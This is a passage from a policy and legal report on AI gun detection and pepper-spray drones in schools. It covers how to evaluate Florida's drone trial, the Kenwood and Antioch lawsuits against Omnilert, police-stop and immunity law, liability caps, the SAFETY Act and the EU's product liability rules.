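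Attackers can adapt. One might wear goggles and a mask to protect against pepper spray, close a door behind him, or press a panic button at the far end of the building to draw the drones away. Some of the actors who play attackers should study the system beforehand and try to beat it, with a prize if they succeed. Their results are weak evidence of how the system would handle tactics they didn't think of.

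### Florida's evaluation

Florida's trial will help the state decide whether to expand the drones statewide, according to Kennedy in *Florida pilot program will use drones to combat school violence*. The state plans to track violent incidents and response times and to use surveys. These measures closely match those Mithril Defense proposed in its request for the money, the Florida Senate's *Local Funding Initiative Request* (2025), which names the company's chief executive, Justin Marston, as the requester. The state may have added conditions in the contract.

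Evaluators will learn almost nothing about the drones by counting violent incidents, because shootings are too rare. Blad's broader count found 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in the United States in 2026 by May 21. Even at that rate, three average schools would together have one about every 1,000 years. Fights are common enough to count, but the company says the drones won't break them up. Yearly totals also vary by chance. If the three schools had 60 violent incidents one year, they could have 40 the next without anything having changed.

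Response times are more useful, since drills can measure them. In News4JAX's *Florida approves $564K for school‑safety drone program; state spending tops $1M* (2026), Marston said the company was working with the University of Florida on an independent study of how much faster drones reach a shooter than officers do. He said the company aimed to incapacitate an attacker within 60 seconds, while The Washington Times had reported a target of 50, which is a good reason to set pass marks in writing before a test. But response times don't show whether a drone reached the right person. They will also apply only near the drones. Deltona's 13 boxes are in places such as the auditorium, cafeteria and gym of a 72-acre campus, and the company did not intend to cover all of it in the trial.

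The company's representative, Taylor Worthington, was asked how it would measure success when it would probably never launch the drones in an attack. Worthington pointed to people's feeling of safety and to deterrence, according to WTXL's *Florida begins deploying drones at schools to stop mass shootings*. Surveys could show whether the drones reassure students or frighten them, which matters to a school, but not whether the drones work, because students can feel safer with a system that would fail in an attack. Shootings are also so rare that nobody could detect a deterrent effect at three schools.

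The funding request also includes "threat intervention success rates" but doesn't define success, and it has no measure of mistaken launches or force against the wrong person. It sets aside $36,000 of the $557,000 for "market research and business development teams" to assess how well the trial worked. Another $25,000 is for hardware and firmware changes during the trial, so the drones at the end may differ from the ones at the start.

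Lawmakers had approved another $564,500 for a second year by late July, before the trial's official start, which WTXL gave as August 1, 2026. Nobody appears to have published results from silent running or from drills with false alarms before the drones went live.

The state could still fix much of this cheaply. Its three schools together have 540 school days in a year. If no mistaken launches occur in that time, that is just enough to show that they happen less than once per school per year. The 3,000 drills, at ten minutes each, would take about 500 hours. Hiring ten actors at $30 an hour would cost $150,000, roughly a quarter of the second year's money. The University of Florida could add false alarms and plain-clothes officers to the drills in which it measures speed.

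### Who tests, what they publish and what ends approval

The state should pay the testers, and the supplier should provide only the equipment and its usual crew. A university or a police academy could run the program if it has no financial tie to the supplier. The supplier should not choose the test scenarios, see them in advance or edit the report. These conditions would prevent a repeat of the spectator sports center's test, in which Evolv allegedly helped to design the test and edit the report.

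Testers should publish their plan and pass marks before the first trial. Researchers published their plan in advance for a trial of police body cameras in Washington, D.C., described in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019). They assigned cameras at random among 2,224 officers and found no clear effect on the use of force or on complaints. Because the plan was already public, nobody could quietly switch to a more favorable measure afterward.

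The final report should list every attempt, including failures and cases in which a pilot asked to use force on a harmless person and the officer refused. It should also give the software version, the number of pilots and the full safety case. Testers should publish how often tricks beat the drones, but withhold the details of those tricks because an attacker could copy them.

Approval should last a year at most. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring whether the cars still meet the measures on which the company based its approval, and a state can do the same with these drones. It should suspend permission to use force if any of the following happens:

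- A pilot uses force on a harmless person. The suspension should cover every school with the system, because they share pilots and software.
- Mistaken launches exceed the promised rate. If 30 schools expect no more than 30 a year, 40 would be reason enough, since chance alone would produce that many less than 5 percent of the time.
- The supplier changes the equipment, software or crew without repeating the relevant tests.
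- The supplier withholds recordings of a launch.

During a suspension, the drones can stay in the building and return to the fourth stage, in which they send video to the police without using force, until the testers have repeated the tests that failed.

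## Who is liable for a wrong alert, a missed weapon or an injury

Even a well-tested system will sometimes harm someone, and a court may then have to decide who pays. No American court appears to have ruled on whether a supplier of gun-detection software is liable for a wrong alert or a missed gun. Two pending lawsuits against Omnilert, one over each kind of error, may produce the first rulings. Until then, districts have to rely on older law about police stops, defective products and government immunity.

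### The Kenwood lawsuit

The four students whom police handcuffed at Kenwood High School over a bag of chips sued on November 17, 2026, in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. They allege that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures for false alerts, and that Omnilert provided its service negligently.

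Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) lists the legal grounds for the students' lawsuit, including Section 1983 (the federal law that lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights), the Maryland Declaration of Rights, negligence and gross negligence. WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026) adds false arrest and false imprisonment. The students want compensatory and punitive damages, and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such software until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

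Omnilert apologized, saying that what the students went through "should not have happened," but defended its system. The company said that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, that the school's safety staff canceled the alert within about two minutes, and that everyone who received the alert was notified. The school system told WCBM that it could not comment on the case.

Omnilert's statement in effect disputes that the company caused the harm, since the principal and the police acted after its part was over. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, said the students must prove a direct link between the product and the harm, but that the later actions of school officials and officers "don't necessarily erase" the company's own negligence (Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). In general, someone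 else's later mistake frees a careless company from liability only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and it is easy to foresee that a principal will act on a gun alert.

The inspector general found that a person zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation, which also helps the students because it concerns how the messages worked. Omnilert can answer that the county chose who received alerts and relied on text messages even though the company also had an app.

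The students' lawyers say that the system reported a 90 percent probability of a gun and that school officials knew it regularly produced false alerts (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026)). If officials knew that most alerts were wrong, the case against the school is stronger, but Omnilert can argue that its 90 percent score did not mislead them.

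The lawsuit may also settle whether the bag looked like a gun, since a judge can order Omnilert to give the unreleased image to the students' lawyers.

### When an alert justifies a stop

Police may briefly stop someone only if they have reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts suggesting that this particular person is involved in a crime. An arrest requires probable cause, a higher standard. Drawing guns or using handcuffs does not automatically turn a stop into an arrest, but a judge will take either into account.

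The closest precedent for a camera alert is *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), in which an anonymous caller told Miami police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Officers frisked him and found one. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the frisk was illegal because the police had no reason to think the caller was reliable. It declined to make an exception for reports of guns, but noted that officials at airports and schools may sometimes search on weaker information.

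Courts have avoided attaching a number to reasonable suspicion, but in a survey published in 1982, federal judges put it at about 31 percent on average. An alert in Baltimore County has at most about a 1 percent chance of being real, which is far below that figure. The grounds for suspicion are much stronger if someone looks at the image and sees a gun, or if a witness reports one.

Two rulings on gunshot alerts show what else judges look for. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), police in Peoria, Illinois, stopped a car leaving a street minutes after a ShotSpotter alert. A federal appeals court allowed the stop because residents had also called 911, the officer arrived quickly and traffic was light. But the judges questioned whether a single alert would have been enough. In *State v. Nimmer* (2022), Milwaukee officers reached the site of an alert within about a minute and saw only one man,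 who sped up and reached for his left side. Wisconsin's highest court upheld the stop.

A gunshot alert is weaker evidence against a student in a crowded hallway than against a man alone on a street at night. It suggests that someone fired, but it points to the student no more than to any of the hundreds of others there.

Courts often allow searches without suspicion, such as scans at an entrance, if everyone goes through the same screening and its purpose is safety. In 2006 a federal appeals court approved random bag searches in the New York subway, partly because riders could refuse and leave. School staff also have more freedom than police to search students. Under *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), they need only reasonable grounds, though the search must not be more intrusive than the situation calls for. A guard who opens a flagged bag therefore faces much less legal risk than an officer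 who points a gun at its owner.

At Kenwood, the officers acted on a message from a colleague. *United States v. Hensley* (1985) allows such a stop only if the sender had reasonable suspicion. The school resource officer had a screenshot from an alert that a police sergeant had helped cancel 11 minutes earlier. Taki Allen's friends seem to have an even stronger case, because the software had flagged only him. Courts disagree about how far police may go in searching a suspect's companions, but standing near a suspect is not by itself grounds for suspicion.

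### Immunity for officers and schools

Qualified immunity protects officers who make an unlawful stop from damages in a federal civil rights case unless they broke a rule that earlier decisions had clearly established. The Kenwood officers will probably say that they were responding to a report of a person with a weapon and did not know about the cancellation. In *Hensley*, the Supreme Court said that officers who reasonably rely on a colleague's request may have a defense of this kind even if the request was groundless.

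The county does not have qualified immunity, but the students must show that its own policy, custom or lack of training caused the violation. To prove a lack of training, they usually need to show a pattern of similar violations that officials ignored. Officials could have known about thousands of false alerts without knowing about any wrongful stops. The armed search at Parkville High School came a few weeks after the Kenwood incident, so it can't show what officials knew beforehand.

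Maryland's constitution offers the students an easier route. State courts do not give officers qualified immunity for violating the state's Declaration of Rights, and the county is liable for its employees' violations without proof of a bad policy. But unlike the federal claims, these claims are subject to a cap on damages. State law limits what a local government pays to $400,000 per person and $800,000 per incident, so four students with large awards would get no more than $200,000 each.

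School staff in Maryland are not personally liable for mistakes at work unless they acted with malice or gross negligence, which may be one reason the complaint alleges gross negligence. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the complaint, the principal later texted colleagues that the item was a bag of chips, with laughing emojis. The texts may anger a jury, but they are weak evidence of how carefully the principal acted before the stop. The school board can claim immunity only for amounts above its insurance limit, or above $400,000 if it insures itself.

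The students are unlikely to win punitive damages from the county, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that local governments do not owe such damages under federal civil rights law. They would also struggle to win them from Omnilert, because Maryland generally requires proof of actual malice for punitive damages in a negligence case.

### Suits over missed weapons

A student shot by a gunman has no easy constitutional claim, because the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the government generally has no constitutional duty to protect people from private violence. The suits over the shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville therefore rest on state law.

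Antonyous Henin, who was 17 when the gunman shot him in the arm, sued Omnilert and System Integrations, which installed the software, on May 1, 2026. He claims that the product was defective, that Omnilert misrepresented it and failed to warn of its limits, and that System Integrations set up the cameras carelessly. WTVF reports that the complaint quotes Omnilert's promise to detect firearms "before a shot is fired" and its chief executive's later concession that the system does not work perfectly all the time.

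Omnilert told WPLN News that the software "did not malfunction in any way" and blames the district's choice of cameras. That defense is stronger against a claim that the product was defective than against a claim that the company failed to warn. Timothy Pastore, a lawyer who has represented security companies, points out that Omnilert could be liable if it did not adequately explain the software's limits to schools, even if the software worked as designed (Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026)).

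Tennessee law creates two further problems for Henin. First, its product liability statute defines a product as a "tangible object or goods," and Omnilert can argue that software is neither. Courts elsewhere have begun to treat some software as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go forward against the company behind the Character.AI chatbot. Second, Tennessee's consumer protection law, which allows triple damages, requires a loss of money or property, a requirement that fits a district that bought the software better than a student who was shot.

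After the shooting, Omnilert took the words "unparalleled reliability" and "saves lives" off its website and added a disclosure about false alerts, according to the complaint. Henin's lawyers treat the changes as an admission. Pastore notes that courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of fault, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make them. That rule does not apply to the archived pages from before the shooting.

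The family of Josselin Corea Escalante, the 16-year-old who died, had already sued the district and Nashville's government in June 2025. According to Nashville Scene, the family alleges that officials ignored the gunman's history of violence and also cites the detection system's failure. Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling on liability.

Each suit leaves out the other's main defendant, and that could reduce what both families receive. Tennessee juries divide fault by percentage, and they can assign a share to someone who is not a defendant. Suppose a jury values Henin's injuries at $1 million and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the district. Omnilert and the installer would then owe $400,000 between them. Henin could not easily collect the rest, since the district isn't a defendant and state law has limited claims against local governments to $300,000 per person. But the companies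 probably can't shift blame to the gunman, because the state's highest court ruled in 1997 that a careless defendant may not reduce its share by blaming an attacker when the attack was the danger it should have guarded against.

The victim of the 2022 stabbing in Utica sued Evolv in 2023, but no ruling or settlement appears to be public. The FTC's allegations about the scanner may help him, but they are not proof, because the FTC settled its case.

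### What a contract can limit

Suppliers' contracts commonly cap the company's liability at about a year's fees, exclude indirect losses, and state that the product may miss weapons. A student who never signed the contract can usually still sue the supplier. The clauses mainly affect whether the district can recover from the supplier what it has to pay. If Baltimore County had to pay $800,000 and its contract capped Omnilert's liability at one year's monitoring fees, the county could recover at most $560,000. Some contracts also require the customer to cover the supplier's losses.

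Courts may refuse to enforce such limits when the supplier was grossly negligent. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a dispatcher at an alarm monitoring company misunderstood a call from a Manhattan skyscraper about the status of its alarm system, then ignored signals of a fire there. New York's highest court held that a jury should decide whether this was gross negligence and that, if it was, the contract would not protect the company. A reviewer who lost track of whether a gun alert was active could make a similar mistake.

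Before signing a contract, a district should negotiate a liability cap well above the annual fee, no cap for injuries to students, and a promise by the supplier to pay for claims caused by its own errors.

### A bystander hit by pepper gel

Suppose staff at a Florida high school report a gunman, and a drone pilot in Austin finds him in a hallway. A sworn school district officer authorizes pepper gel. Some of it hits a 15-year-old with asthma who is running past, and she spends a week in intensive care. A jury would value her injuries at $900,000.

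She could sue the pilot for negligence. A court would ask whether a careful pilot would have fired with her so close, allowing for the emergency. Aiming at the gunman does not excuse carelessness toward her. Florida's self-defense law protects people from lawsuits by the person they used force against, but it does not mention bystanders. A federal civil rights claim would be much harder to win. The pilot was not trying to stop her, so the Fourth Amendment probably would not apply, and she would need to show behavior so extreme that it "shocks the conscience." It is unclear whether the pilot could claim qualified immunity. The Supreme Court denied it to guards at a private prison in 1997 and allowed it for a private lawyer working for a city in 2012.

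Mithril Defense, the drone company, must normally pay for harm caused by its pilot's negligence. It could also be directly at fault, for example if it had too few pilots on duty. If the nozzle sprayed wider than the manual stated, or an update delayed the controls, an injured bystander could claim that the drone was defective without proving that anyone was careless. Florida has allowed such claims by bystanders since 1976. The company might reply that it provides a service, not a product, but The Washington Times reports that it charges roughly $9,000 for a box of three drones.

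The company has insurance for up to $5 million per bystander injury from a pepper round or flash grenade, according to the same report, which would cover her $900,000. The report's description of the coverage does not mention ramming. Ordinary business policies often exclude injuries from aircraft, so a district should read the policy itself and have the insurer add the district to it.

But the company might try to avoid paying by arguing that it is the school's agent. Florida protects government agents from personal liability unless they acted in bad faith, with malice or with reckless disregard for safety, and its courts decide who is an agent largely by how much control the government has. Requiring a school officer to authorize force is good for safety, but it strengthens the company's argument by giving the school more control. If the argument succeeded, she could sue only the school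 district, and Florida has long capped such claims at $200,000 per person and $300,000 per incident. She would lose $700,000 of her award unless the legislature passed a special bill for her. The contract should state that the company is an independent contractor and will not claim the state's immunity.

The cap leaves less for each victim when many people are hurt. In 2020 Florida's Supreme Court ruled, in a suit by a Parkland victim's father against the school board, that a mass shooting is a single incident, so all the victims would share a single $300,000 cap. Legislators have repeatedly tried to raise the limits, so a district should check the current ones.

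The school district might also be negligent if it had given the company an outdated floor plan or if a teacher had raised a false alarm without looking. Florida courts generally do not review a government's policy choices, such as the decision to buy drones, but they do review how staff carry them out. The officer who authorized the gel has the same protection as other government employees, and any claim would be against the agency, under the same cap.

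No state appears to have passed an immunity law specifically for school drones, but a 2024 Tennessee law could serve as a model. It allows trained school staff to carry handguns and shields districts from damages over how staff use those guns or fail to use them. A similar law for drones would leave the girl with only the company to sue. If the law also covered the company, nobody would have to pay her.

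### The SAFETY Act

The federal SAFETY Act, under which DHS approves security products, would not apply to the pepper gel case or to Kenwood. It covers only claims that arise from an act of terrorism, and the Secretary of Homeland Security must declare that one took place. The definition does not require a political motive, so a Secretary could declare a school shooting an act of terrorism if it was an unlawful attack using weapons meant to cause mass injury. No Secretary appears ever to have made such a declaration, even after the Boston Marathon bombing.

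If a Secretary of Homeland Security declared an attack an act of terrorism under the SAFETY Act, victims would have to sue in federal court and could not get punitive damages. A supplier whose product DHS had designated under the Act would owe no more than the insurance DHS had required it to carry. Victims could sue only the supplier over the product's failure, not the school. If DHS had also certified the product, which is a higher level of approval, the supplier would have a strong defense against paying anything unless victims showed that it committed fraud or willful misconduct in its application to DHS.

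The hotel owner MGM invoked the SAFETY Act after a gunman killed 58 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017. It asked federal courts to rule that it owed the victims nothing, because a security contractor with a certification under the act had worked at the event. Victims were outraged to be named as defendants. No court decided the question, and in 2019 MGM agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million.

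The act probably weakens the incentive to test. A detector's worst failure is to miss a gunman who kills many people, and the act could limit what the supplier pays when that happens. The limit could apply even if the supplier had never measured its detection rate, as long as it told DHS the truth. Supporters reply that without the cap, insurers might refuse to cover these products. They can add that a supplier who hides bad results from DHS risks losing the defense.

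But the protection has never come into effect, so a company that expects lawsuits like Henin's still has good reason to test. Congress could strengthen that reason by limiting the liability cap to suppliers that publish independently measured detection rates and false alarm counts.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI systems, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. That removes the argument that Omnilert could make in Tennessee. The directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into their own laws. Scanners on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial modification can make an older product count as new.

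A victim has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to fulfill that purpose. A scanner missing a seven-inch knife is a good example of such a failure, although nobody is entitled to expect a scanner to catch everything. A supplier that advertises "weapon-free zones" would raise the level of safety that people are entitled to expect.

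Under the directive, once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can also order the company to disclose the evidence it has. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a likely defect or causal link if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it.

If the Kenwood stop had happened in the EU under these rules, the students could have claimed for psychological harm, provided that a doctor recognized it as a medical condition. Allen was in therapy a month later. A manufacturer owes the full amount even when someone else's mistake contributed, so Omnilert could not have reduced its liability to the students by blaming the principal, though it could then have tried to recover part of the money from the principal. It also could not have used a contract clause to limit its liability to the students.

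The students would still have to prove that the software was defective, which a single false alert might not show. The company's human reviewers provide a service rather than a product, so their mistakes would probably fall under each country's ordinary negligence law. So would the mistakes of schools and police.

### The records that decide a case

Most of these disputes turn on facts that only the district or the supplier can document.

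| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Alert log, showing when each message went out and who opened it | Whether the Kenwood principal had seen the cancellation |
| The original clip and the exact image that reviewers saw | Whether a careful person would have taken the bag for a gun |
| Each reviewer's decision, with the time it took | Whether reviewers looked closely or just agreed with the software |
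| Police dispatch recordings | What officers knew when they drew their guns |
| Software version, settings and a map of connected cameras | Whether the software at Antioch missed the gun or never had it in view |
| Training attendance | Whether the district had taught staff what a cancellation means |
| The contract, test reports and the supplier's website on the day of purchase | What the supplier promised and which limits it disclosed |
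| Drone video, signal delay and the name of whoever authorized force | Whether the pilot could have seen the bystander in time |

Schools often record over camera footage within weeks, but students have years to sue. In Maryland, someone injured as a child generally has until age 21 to bring a negligence claim, so a district should keep everything about an incident involving a 14-year-old for at least seven years. Anyone who expects a lawsuit must preserve the evidence. If a party destroys electronic records on purpose, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavorable to that party.

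The supplier holds many of these records and may delete them when the contract ends, or may go out of business. The contract should give the district its own copy of every alert, in a form it can open without the supplier's software.

A district takes a legal risk if it doesn't count false alarms, though some lawyers may advise against counting because the records would show that the district knew about the problem. The supplier has the same data and a court can obtain it, and a district that never counted them would have a hard time arguing that it took reasonable care. Counts help a district most when it can show what it changed because of them, such as sending alerts to fewer people.
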